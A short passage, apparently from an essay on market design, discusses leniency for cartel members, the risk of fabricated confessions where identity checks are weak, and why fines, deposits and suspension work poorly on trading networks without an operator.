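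One alternative is leniency, which rewards the first member of a cartel to confess. It produces evidence from inside the group, so the operator relies less on suspicious patterns. But where identity checks are weak, a fraudster could create a fake accomplice and use its "confession" to accuse a competitor.

All these penalties require someone who can collect a fine or exclude a trader. On a network without an operator, traders would have to lock up a deposit in advance, which is again hardest for small ones. Suspension would work even less well, because a cheat could register again for a few cents. An honest trader with two years of good ratings would lose them all by re-registering.
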